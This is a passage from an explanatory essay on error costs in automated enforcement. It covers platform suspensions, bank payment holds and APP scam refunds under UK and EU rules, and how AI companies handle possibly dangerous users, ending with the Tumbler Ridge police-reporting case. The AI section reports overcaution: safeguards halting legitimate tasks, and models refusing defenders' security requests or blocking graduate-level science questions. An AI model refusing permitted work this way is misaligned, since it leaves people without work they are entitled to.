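Where the law requires a report, a company can't wait until it is certain. But it can have a person look at an unfamiliar image first, and include any innocent explanation in the report. If it later concludes it was wrong, it should tell the authorities as well as the user. It could also block the suspect photo and stop the father from sharing files while leaving his email open, so he could find the doctor's message.

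### When speed matters more

In some cases, waiting for a careful review would do more harm than a mistaken suspension. Meta describes a case in which someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each change looked harmless to a reviewer, but the AI detected a takeover from the combination and prevented it. These signals are much like those that got Lena suspended, so a system this sensitive will also mistakenly suspend some people who are on holiday.

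For a suspected takeover, the platform can sign out every device, block changes to the password and bank details, and stop outgoing messages until the owner proves who they are. For that check, it should use contact details from before the suspicious login, since a thief may have replaced them. Read-only mode would be a bad choice here because the thief could still read private messages.

The platform should also avoid accusing the owner. If Meta had told Rodney that it had locked her accounts because of a possible break-in, she could have concentrated on proving her identity. Instead, she had to answer for material she hadn't posted.

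Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts rose by more than 30% in the US and Canada that year. This is a relative increase, so the rate could have risen from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 78%. But making recovery too easy is dangerous. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to The Next Web.

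Active scams also call for speed, because a scammer can reach new victims every hour. Meta removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025. Many accounts that exist only for fraud have no honest owner to harm, so a platform can close a week-old account with no friends on weaker evidence than it would need for a business page with ten years of customers. For an older account, it can immediately stop advertisements, payouts and all outgoing messages while someone investigates. Blocking only messages to strangers wouldn't be enough, because the scammer may already be talking to a victim who is about to pay.

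The right response to suspected child abuse depends on what the system has found. More than 660,000 of Meta's reports in that quarter involved inappropriate interactions with children, which can include an adult trying to arrange a meeting. If the messages suggest this, the platform should stop all contact immediately, even if that means suspending the whole account. If the system has instead found a photo that nobody else has seen, the platform can block it within seconds, then take a day to find out whether it was meant for a doctor before closing an account that holds ten years of someone's email.

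## Is blocking a payment easier to reverse than letting it through?

Blocking a payment is usually easier to reverse than letting it through. If a bank holds a genuine payment by mistake, it can release it, and the money arrives late but complete. Money sent to a fraudster is harder to recover, because someone has to find it before he moves it on. This difference is the main reason to let fraud software stop payments on weak evidence. The difference disappears when a payment has to arrive by a certain time, because releasing the money afterwards doesn't undo the missed deadline.

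### From a declined card to a closed account

Fraud software can intervene before a payment, during it, or against the whole account.

| Measure | What reversing it takes | What the customer may still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Declined card | Approving a second attempt | A purchase that couldn't wait |
| Request for more proof | The customer supplying it | A few minutes, or the purchase if her phone is dead |
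| Delayed transfer | Releasing the money | Anything that depended on its arriving on time |
| Frozen balance | Unfreezing the account | Every payment due in the meantime |
| Closed account | Reopening it, or opening one elsewhere | Income sent to the old account, and bills it should have paid |

Asking for a code is a quick way to stop a thief from using a stolen card. It does little against an authorised push payment (APP) scam, in which a fraudster persuades the customer to send the money herself. She has the phone, knows the password and will enter the code. The bank has to find out why she is paying, which takes longer.

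How long there is to reverse a payment depends on when it becomes final, after which neither the payer nor her bank can take it back without somebody else's cooperation. With a card, the bank approves the purchase in seconds, but the customer can often dispute the charge weeks later. A bank transfer offers less protection. The UK's Faster Payments System moves money between banks almost instantly, and once the money arrives, the sending bank can only ask for it back.

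By then the money may have moved again. Fraudsters use "mules", people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on, sometimes to other mules. According to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), UK customers lost £459.7 million in more than 230,000 APP scams in 2023, and 98% of this fraud went through Faster Payments.

### One fraud score, two payments

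Suppose a bank customer, Ruth, makes two transfers on the same morning. One is £2,000 to a gardener she has never paid before, for work next month. The other is a £40,000 house deposit, which her lawyer must receive today. The bank's software correctly estimates that each has a 10% chance of being a scam.

If the bank mistakenly holds the gardener's money until tomorrow, Ruth loses perhaps £10 worth of time and patience. If it mistakenly holds the deposit for that long, the seller may choose another buyer. Suppose losing the purchase would cost Ruth £10,000 in wasted fees and temporary rent.

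| | Gardener | House deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the bank sends a scam payment | £2,000 | £40,000 |
| Loss if it holds a genuine payment until tomorrow | £10 | £10,000 |
| Expected loss from sending | £200 | £4,000 |
| Expected loss from holding | £9 | £9,000 |
| Action threshold | 0.5% | 20% |

The bank should hold the gardener's payment and send the deposit, even though the deposit puts twenty times as much money at risk. A rule that holds the largest payments would make the wrong decision on both.

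The bank may do better to delay the payment than to block it or let it through. A delay does Ruth almost no harm unless she misses the deadline and loses the house. If it is eleven in the morning and the lawyer needs the deposit by five, the bank can hold it for an hour and ask Ruth to ring the lawyer. She should use the number on an old letter, since a fraudster may have sent the email with the account details. If it is already half past four, there may be no time for this.

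Fraud software could ask customers when a payment has to arrive and move urgent payments up the queue for review. It should not exempt them from review, because scammers often invent deadlines, and a scammer who knew that urgent payments got less scrutiny would tell his victims to say theirs was urgent.

The table also assumes that a hold always stops a scam, but some victims trust the scammer more than the bank and insist on paying. If a hold saves the money only half the time, the threshold rises to 1% for the gardener and 33% for the deposit.

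### What UK banks may do on suspicion

A UK bank must normally get a transfer to the payee's bank by the end of the next business day. HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, in force since 30 October 2024, allow the payer's bank to take longer under certain conditions:

- By the end of that next business day, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by somebody other than the payer.
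- It may use the extra time only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide whether to send the money.
- The delay can't last longer than this requires, or beyond the end of the fourth business day after the bank received the order.
- The bank must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons and anything she needs to do, unless telling her would be unlawful. This, too, has to happen by the end of the next business day.
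- It owes her any charges and interest that the delay causes, even if it never sends the payment.

The limit is counted in business days, although HM Treasury's memorandum describes the extension as "up to a further 72 hours". If Ruth gives the order on a Thursday, the bank has until the end of the following Wednesday. The power covers sterling transfers within the UK that the payer starts, so it excludes card payments and transfers abroad.

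The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK banks, explains in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that "reasonable grounds to suspect" require an objective factual basis. This is more than speculation but less than knowledge, and it is not a probability. An unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious, because even people with steady habits sometimes make one. By this standard, a large payment to a new payee would justify a closer look but not, on its own, a delay. If two other customers had reported the same receiving account that morning, the bank would have a factual basis for delaying the payment.

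The FCA's draft guidance listed warning signs of fraud. Most respondents who commented on the list wanted it changed or removed, partly because banks might feel obliged to delay any payment that showed one of the signs. Others wanted to keep it to protect genuine payments. The FCA removed it, which leaves banks free to respond to new scams but gives customers less to cite when a bank delays a payment without good reason.

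A bank must have grounds to suspect each payment it delays, so it can't hold a whole category, such as all transfers to new payees. It must also send the money as soon as it has cleared the payment, rather than wait out the four days. The FCA expects the money to stay in the customer's account and earn interest during the hold, although the customer can't spend it.

If the bank still has only its original suspicion when the time runs out, it must send the payment or refuse it under its ordinary terms. A refusal may not prevent the fraud, because the victim can try again through another bank. HM Treasury hopes that a few days and a conversation will "break the spell" of the fraudster.

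Holds can also confuse people who don't know about them. Payment firms told the FCA about purchases in which a customer approves a transfer through a payment app, but her bank delays it. The shop receives no money, assumes she has cancelled and keeps the goods. The payment may then go through days later, and the app cannot cancel it.

### Ten seconds in the EU

The EU gives banks much less time. Its Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires an instant transfer in euros to reach the payee within ten seconds, at any hour. No reviewer can investigate a payment that quickly, so the software must either send it or reject it.

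The law requires the bank to do part of its checking before the customer confirms the payment, by comparing the payee's name with the account number and warning her if they don't match. This would help Ruth if a fraudster had put his own account number in an email from her lawyer, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to invest in a fraudulent company that gives its real name.

In November 2025, the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a broader Payment Services Regulation, which would require banks to refund customers tricked by fraudsters posing as their bank. UK rules also cover many other kinds of scam.

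### How many alarms are false?

The best official UK figures are for fraud alerts, and they don't show how many alerts were mistaken. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks the government's impact assessments, reports in its 2024 opinion on the delay regulations that between 2.7 million and 16.4 million payments generate a potential fraud alert, or 0.04% to 0.24% of all payments. The estimates come from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. An earlier draft gave 16 to 27 million, before the Treasury corrected a spreadsheet error.

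These figures don't give a rate of false declines, because some alerts are correct and a bank doesn't have to block every payment that triggers one. The Treasury's calculations divided alerts into scams and "false flags", but the RPC wanted a clearer account of which assumptions came from data and which from UK Finance's judgement. The RPC also rated the plan for monitoring the new power as weak.

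Better figures may come from banks' records. The FCA expects banks to record why they delayed each payment, how long the delay lasted and whether the money was eventually sent. It began collecting this data informally and planned to consult on a permanent system later.

Even complete records would leave some doubt about the error rate, because a scam will look like a false alarm if the victim vouches for the scammer and the bank releases the payment. The records can also show what looks like a prevented scam when a customer with a genuine payment gave up after two phone calls.

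A low error rate can still affect many people. Suppose a bank wrongly stops one in every 1,000 genuine payments. If the mistakes were independent of each other, a customer who makes 500 payments a year would have a 39% chance of at least one:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The mistakes are likely to cluster. If the software rates payments from a certain country as risky, it may decline Ruth's card at the airport, the hotel and the restaurant on the same evening. Once she has confirmed the first payment, the bank should treat her answer as evidence about the others. Otherwise she has to confirm all three separately, and she may have no other way to pay.

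### How refunds change the calculation

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams on Faster Payments. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), sets out the rules. The customer's bank normally has five business days to pay, and the bank that received the money bears half the cost. The customer's bank may deduct up to £100 and needn't refund more than £85,000 per claim. It can refuse if the customer wasn't careful enough, for example because she ignored its warnings, unless she was vulnerable in a way that made it hard to protect herself. Transfers abroad, payments to crypto exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts don't qualify.

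The PSR's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* reports that banks resolved 84% of claims within five business days in the first nine months. A refund compensates the victim with the bank's money, while the fraudster keeps what was stolen, so refund rates don't measure how much stolen money banks recover.

For the customer, however, refunds can make a scam payment easier to reverse than a mistaken block. If a scammer takes £5,000 from her and her claim qualifies, she gets at least £4,900 back, probably within a week. If her bank mistakenly holds £5,000 that she needed to secure a flat, and the landlord chooses another tenant, the delay regulations entitle her only to charges and interest, as HM Treasury specifically excluded compensation for lost opportunities.

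Like the marketplace that bore little of the harm of a wrongful suspension, the bank has a reason to be too cautious, and with exactly the payments that can't wait. If Ruth's £40,000 deposit went to a scammer, her bank would have to bear £20,000 of the refund. If it wrongly held the deposit past the deadline, it might spend £50 on staff time, interest and charges. The bank would save money by holding the deposit whenever the chance of a scam exceeded

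50 / (50 + 20,000) ≈ 0.25%

The threshold was 20% when everybody's losses were counted. Ruth might move to another bank, but losing one customer is unlikely to close a gap that large. The two thresholds would be closer if banks had to pay for losses they could have foreseen, at least when the customer had told them about a deadline and proved it.

The incentive to prevent scams seems to have had some effect. Frontier Economics found that monthly scam losses on Faster Payments were about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Making receiving banks pay a share of refunds was an important change, because they had generally paid nothing before and so had little financial reason to look for money mules. Sending banks that belonged to an earlier voluntary scheme refunded 68% of losses in 2023, while most other sending banks refunded 17%.

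It is hard to tell how much of the fall the refund rule caused. The rule applied to every bank at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison. Losses fell most at the banks with the highest earlier fraud rates, which fits the theory that banks responded to the new costs, but unusually high rates also tend to fall without any intervention. The power to delay payments also started three weeks after the refund rule, and Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* lists it as outside the evaluation. The 21% fall therefore cannot be attributed to refunds alone or used to measure the effect of delaying payments.

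UK Finance's figures show no comparable fall. It reported scam losses on Faster Payments of £460.9 million in 2025, about the same as total APP losses in 2023. As the PSR explains, UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the scam happens. Investment scams can take victims years to notice, so many of the claims in the 2025 figure are probably for scams that began before the rule. For the same reason, the first-year data can't show whether the rule reduced long-running scams.

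Frontier Economics puts the refund rule's extra costs to banks at £44–56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. But fraudsters may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover, since international scams rose by £39 million. If the rule caused all of that rise, and scams not yet reported fell by a further £18 million, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule was probably worthwhile, because fraud would otherwise have grown.

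After the change, banks refunded 65% of victims' losses, up from 54%. The PSR (2026) dashboard shows a higher rate, 87–89% each quarter, because it covers only claims within the rule. Rates at individual banks ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because they record cases differently.

The UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) found no evidence that refunds make customers significantly more careless, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026). Only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so this may be an early result. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the PSR plans to consult on the rules in December.

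### Missed wages and frozen takings

Delaying one payment can harm people who have no dealings with the bank. Suppose a builder pays his employees on a Thursday, and his bank holds the wages until the following Wednesday. One employee's rent payment fails, and her landlord charges her a fee. The bank must cover charges the builder incurs because of the delay, but the employee isn't its customer for this payment, so she would have to ask the builder for the money, and he may not think the delay was his fault.

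HM Treasury expected little effect on small businesses, partly because businesses were the victims in only 2.9% of the relevant scams in 2022. But that figure doesn't count false positives like the builder's, and businesses could make up a much larger share of those if their payments are bigger or less regular. A larger company can agree with its bank that the power to delay won't apply to it, but the smallest businesses can't.

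Freezing a whole balance does more damage than blocking one payment because it stops every payment at once. Suppose a café has £18,000 in its account, and the bank suspects that £1,500 of it came from a scam. If the bank freezes everything, the café can't pay its staff, rent or suppliers. Where the law allows it, the bank could set aside the £1,500 and leave the rest available so that the café could stay open.

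The four-day limit applies to the bank sending a payment, so it doesn't protect the café, whose bank has received one. Receiving banks must normally make money available at once, but the FCA's guidance allows a delay if releasing it would break money-laundering or terrorist-financing law, or if the bank can't yet tell whether it would, for reasons outside its control. The bank should then act "as quickly as practicable", but the guidance sets no number of days.

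### When the bank can't explain

UK banks that suspect money laundering have to report it, and tipping off the customer can be a crime if it might harm an investigation. The rule exists because a launderer who learns that his bank has reported him can empty his other accounts and destroy his records. But it also covers innocent customers, so a café owner who has done nothing wrong may be told only that the bank is reviewing her account.

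She then can't answer the suspicion. If she knew that the bank was worried about the £1,500, she could send the invoice for a wedding she had catered. Otherwise, she might send her tax return and a copy of her passport, neither of which would help. A freeze without an explanation should therefore need stronger evidence than one the customer can challenge, just as the marketplace needed stronger evidence when appeals were less likely to succeed. Under money-laundering law, however, suspicion alone can trigger both the freeze and the lack of explanation.

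A bank can still give a customer it suspects a chance to clear herself. It could routinely ask for invoices behind a range of incoming payments, including some it doesn't suspect, so that the request doesn't reveal suspicion. An outside reviewer could also test the bank's evidence without sharing it with her. The bank has to be routinely vague about ordinary delays too, because if it explained each of them in detail and went quiet only when it suspected money laundering, its silence would tip off the customer.

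### Closing the account

In the UK, HM Treasury's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* require a bank to give at least 90 days' notice before closing a customer's account if the contract began on or after 28 April 2026. The bank must explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, and say how to complain, including to the Financial Ombudsman Service if the customer has that right. Customers with older open-ended contracts can still receive as little as two months' notice.

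Giving notice before closing an account prevents much of the harm that reopening it couldn't repair. With 90 days' notice, the café owner can open an account elsewhere, give the new number to her customers and move her rent and payroll. If the bank closed the account overnight and reopened it a month later, she might have lost her staff by then.

Customers have the least protection where a mistake is most likely to come from fraud software. A bank doesn't have to give any notice under these rules if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has used or will use the account in connection with a serious crime. The same applies if it can't complete the identity and background checks that money-laundering law requires. If a customer threatens staff or got the account by giving false information, the bank must still send a notice with reasons but doesn't have to wait 90 days.

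"Reasonable grounds to suspect" is also the test for delaying a single transfer by a few days. The law therefore requires similar evidence for a hold that the bank can lift with a phone call and for a closure that can put a café out of business. But a bank can stop a payment on reasonable suspicion and wait for stronger evidence from the investigation before closing the account.

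## What do AI companies do when a user may be dangerous?

An AI company can read what a user asks but often can't tell why they're asking. A question about breaking into a hospital's network may come from a criminal or from an engineer the hospital pays to protect it. The company can respond in several ways, and it can reverse most of them. The table lists these responses roughly in order of how much harm each does if it's a mistake, starting with the least harmful.

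| Response | What a mistake costs an innocent user | How the company can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse or stop one answer | A few minutes, or a night's work if nobody is watching | Answer the next attempt |
| Switch to a less capable model | A worse answer | Switch back |
| Restrict some topics or features | The use of them | Lift the restriction |
| Ask for proof of identity or age | Private information, or access if the user won't give it | Drop the demand, though the user has already shared the information |
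| Suspend the account | Time, work and perhaps saved conversations | Reinstate the account |
| Report the user to the police | A police visit, a record, the trust of people who hear of it | Send a correction |

Which action does more harm can depend on the circumstances. Refusing to help a user during an emergency may do more harm than suspending their account for a week.

### Refusing one request

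OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, runs extra automated checks on some requests about cybersecurity and biology. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a check may delay the answer or end without an answer, and a notice about the check doesn't by itself mean the company has found a violation. The user can try again with a narrower question. Because a mistaken check usually takes only a few minutes of the user's time, weak evidence is enough to justify one.

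A mistaken intervention is more disruptive when the model is working alone. OpenAI warns that the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action, but when businesses run the model in their own software through OpenAI's programming interface (API), the task stops without that review.

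Security teams are especially exposed to mistaken refusals, because defending a system can look much like attacking it. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said such refusals forced it to use an alternative. Suppose a firm discovers a break-in and asks a model to analyse the attacker's code. If the model refuses and the firm needs an hour to set up another one, the attacker has an extra hour to copy customer records. As with Ruth's house deposit, lifting the block the next day doesn't make up for the delay.

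Fortune also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presented this as an improvement in refusing inappropriate requests. The result doesn't show how often Astra refuses requests from defenders.

### Switching to a less capable model

Anthropic often passes a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of the company's most capable models, and everything else those models read. A paper that a biologist uploads can therefore trigger a switch even if her question is harmless. Flagged biology requests currently go to Opus 5, and flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity go to the older Opus 4.8.

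After a switch to a weaker model, the user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the classifier may then flag the conversation again if it still contains the flagged request. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar process for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, except that attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning are blocked outright.

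Fable 5's safeguards against helping to develop advanced AI models were at first invisible to users. Anthropic made them visible after complaints, according to *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. A researcher can't contest a safeguard she doesn't know about, just as Jonas can't contest a hidden limit on his post.

Anthropic deliberately set a low threshold for blocking biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The expected-cost rule also supports a low threshold. If helping someone build a biological weapon is a million times as bad as giving a student a weaker answer, the threshold is about a one-in-a-million chance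 of misuse.

In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. This figure doesn't give a false positive rate, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of the remaining fallbacks came from innocent questions. Fable still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic doesn't recommend it for professional drug development.

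Such filters can be broad enough to block many harmless questions. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18%, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score fell to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The filters must have blocked more than a third of the questions, even though they came from a published exam and not from someone building a weapon. In Anthropic's own apps, an Opus model would have answered the blocked questions, so users would lose less than the drop suggests.

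Users may be charged for requests that are blocked by mistake. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, and for blocked requests in two other categories, AI development and attempts to extract a model's reasoning. It says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories, though it gives no figures. An attacker who sends thousands of test requests will notice the charge, but innocent customers pay it too, which slightly weakens the company's financial reason to avoid mistakes.

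According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model for which the company rerouted suspected cyber requests. Classifiers sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, and affected accounts could regain the newer model by joining a verification programme. OpenAI planned to move from checks on accounts to checks on single requests in most cases. This would help innocent users, because a mistake would worsen one answer instead of affecting everything they ask until the company corrects it.

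OpenAI still makes judgements about the person, however. According to its safety documentation for Astra, it has trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A security researcher flagged by mistake would get refusals that her colleagues don't, and might never find out why.

### Asking for proof of identity

Verification offers those researchers a way out. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift at OpenAI in April, from restricting what its models can do towards checking who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products, and has two levels:

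- **Daybreak Blue** is for defensive work such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Approved people and organisations get fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol.
- **Daybreak Red** is for advanced security testing. It is open to approved organisations, with few exceptions for individuals, and also reduces refusals on Astra.

OpenAI requires users to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Approval doesn't remove every safeguard, and for most newer models users have to turn on the lighter restrictions themselves. Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. Since 1 October, they have also needed a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Anthropic runs similar programmes for security and life science organisations.

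Checking a user's passport confirms who they are but not what they intend. It gives the company some evidence that a request is legitimate, and it makes misuse riskier for users once they have given their real name. Verification is therefore most useful when the company can't tell much from the request alone, as in the hospital engineer's case.

It also creates new mistakes. If the check fails, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or explain the reasons for it, so an honest applicant can't answer them. OpenAI also withdrew Daybreak Blue from some users after correcting a fault in its verification process. The company apologised and called the fault its own error, but those users have to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. A person who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the whole account permanently.

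### Treating a user as a teenager

ChatGPT restricts some topics for users who appear to be under 18. It predicts age from signals such as the subjects a person discusses, the hours they are active and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that when the company isn't confident about someone's age, it will "default to a safer experience". Since August, that experience has been ChatGPT for Teens, announced in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It reduces graphic violence, sexual or violent role play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, among other things.

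The account stays open, and the owner can keep using it without proving anything. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an adult can lift the restrictions by verifying their age through an outside company, Persona. Persona checks a live selfie, a government identity document or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives the person's date of birth or an estimate of their age, but not the document. It then stops predicting that user's age.

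OpenAI promised in January that adults mistaken for teens by its age prediction system would always have a fast, simple way to restore full access. According to its current help page, the availability of age verification varies by account, but adults can verify their age at any time if an updated prediction has moved them to the teen version.

The restriction is easy to reverse, but disclosing personal information to prove one's age isn't. If an adult sends a copy of her passport and somebody steals it during those seven days, she can't make the information secret again. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* found that many misjudged adults objected mainly to handing over more personal details to clear themselves. An adult who refuses stays in the teen version, so the mistake is no longer temporary.

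The system's best-known error rate is for mistaking minors for adults, which it did about 12% of the time, according to a Sherwood News report citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but doesn't say how often it mistakes adults for minors. If 100 of every 1,000 users were minors, the system would recognise 88 of them at that 12% error rate. If it also mistook 10% of the 900 adults for minors, it would put 178 people in the teen version, and 90 of them, just over half, would be adults.

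### Banning the account

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many of those bans it overturns. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) contains the latest figures, Anthropic (2025) contains those for 2024, and an August 2025 update contains those for early 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
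| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the following half-year, almost eight times as many. It doesn't break the total down by reason. The 11.4 million isn't a count of dangerous people, because Anthropic also bans people for opening an account from a country it doesn't serve, and one spammer may own thousands of accounts.

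The appeals don't give an error rate either, because users appealed only 3.5% of the bans. If the overturned bans were all mistakes, and the only mistakes, Anthropic was wrong in 0.4% of cases. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, it made about 1.2 million mistakes. If the true rate was one in twenty, or 570,000 accounts, only about one wrongly banned user in fourteen got the account back, a far smaller share than in the worst of the marketplace's appeal processes, which reinstated half.

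Anthropic lets people whose personal accounts it has banned for breaking its usage policy log in to export their data. This is better than the permanent deletion that Meta threatened in Camille Hanson's case, but a copy of old conversations won't help a programmer who needs the account to finish a project on time.

### Reporting a user to the police

A company can reopen an account but can't undo a report to the police, as in the case of the father who photographed his son's infection. Suppose a novelist spends several evenings asking a chatbot how one of her characters would plan a school shooting. If the company reports her, police may come to her home while her children are there.

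The evidence behind such reports varies in strength. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026. In 12,614 cases, an uploaded file matched a known illegal image, which is strong evidence. Another 2,018 reports came from a classifier that judges images nobody has catalogued, which is weaker evidence. Anthropic's figures don't show how many reports of either kind proved mistaken.

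OpenAI set its own threshold for reporting threats of violence to the police, and that threshold was publicly disputed after a mass shooting. In June 2025, its automated system flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether to ban the user and tell the police. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated the case, and some urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report it.

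On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the attack. It told CityNews that a referral to police had required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). It said it avoided over-enforcement to protect users' privacy and prevent the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause.

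Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gives the most detailed account of what changed in a letter to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). She writes that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for reporting users several months before. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the June 2025 account. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, periodic reviews of OpenAI's automated detection thresholds, and better detection of banned users who return. The shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name.

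The old test combined how likely an attack is ("credible") with how soon it might happen ("imminent"). Waiting when an attack is months away makes sense only if the company will learn more in the meantime. OpenAI banned the account it was watching and didn't know about the other one, so it had little chance of noticing if the danger became imminent.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted companies to report more, and said that any company with such an opportunity should "escalate further" (Carrier Management, 2026). A good argument for this is that the police can combine warnings that no company sees together. CityNews reports that the gaming platform Roblox had also banned the shooter, over a game that encouraged virtual shooting sprees, and that posts attributed to her on another site described watching violence as addictive. Together, these weak pieces of evidence might have justified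 a police visit.

Detection of rare crimes still produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning a mass killing. A detector catches 40 of them and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users, or about 5,000, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Reviewers then pass 30 of the real cases and 250 of the false ones to the police, so about 11% of those reports are correct.

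Whether 11% is enough depends on what a report achieves. Say a mass killing does 1,000 times as much harm as a mistaken report, and one report in twenty about a real plan prevents the killing. The expected benefit of reporting a real case is then 50 units, and the threshold is

1 / (1 + 50) ≈ 2%

The company should report the reviewed cases but not the raw flags. If a mistaken report does ten times as much harm as assumed, the threshold rises to 10 / 60, or about 17%, and the company shouldn't report the reviewed cases either. It is reasonable to assume that much harm where the police are violent, or where a government would use the reports to find its critics.

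Privacy is the main argument for a higher threshold. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that experts urged caution as the government threatened a new law, because companies would have to balance public safety against surveillance of their users. A low threshold could also make people less safe. Someone with violent thoughts may stop telling the chatbot about them if he fears being reported to the police, and then the chatbot can't direct him to help. If companies send the police thousands of poor reports, the police may start to ignore them, much as Axelsson expected security officers to ignore alarms when too many were false.

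The attack shows that OpenAI should have reported this account, but it doesn't settle the argument, because a threshold applies to every account that looked the same in June 2025, and most of their owners may never have hurt anybody. Nobody can know whether a police visit eight months earlier would have prevented the attack. To judge the new criteria, outsiders would need to know how many people OpenAI reports and what the police find. In the letter, O'Leary promises work on transparency about reporting but provides neither.

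The threshold for alerting the police may not have been the main problem. Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, a looser written test would help only if people without a stake in the company's image applied it. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California over the failure to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

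Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged the Canadian government to include chatbots in a planned law on online harms. A law could set one standard for all companies, require them to publish their numbers and govern what a report to the police contains. If a company sends only the relevant messages, says that the user may be writing fiction and has a person available to answer questions, the police can begin with a phone call. A call does much less harm to a novelist than a visit from two officers, and the police can still visit if the call goes badly.

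## When should a system abstain and leave the decision to a person?

A system abstains when it leaves a decision to a person. OpenAI's staff, for example, debated the Tumbler Ridge account because an automated system had flagged it for them. Abstaining can prevent mistakes, but it takes reviewers' time, and the case stays unresolved until someone decides it.

### When passing a case on is worth the cost

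Suppose that a mistake costs 1 and passing a case to a person costs *d*. If the software is right with probability *c*, deciding the case itself has an expected cost of 1 − *c*. It should therefore decide only when 1 − *c* is less than *d*, or

*c* > 1 − *d*

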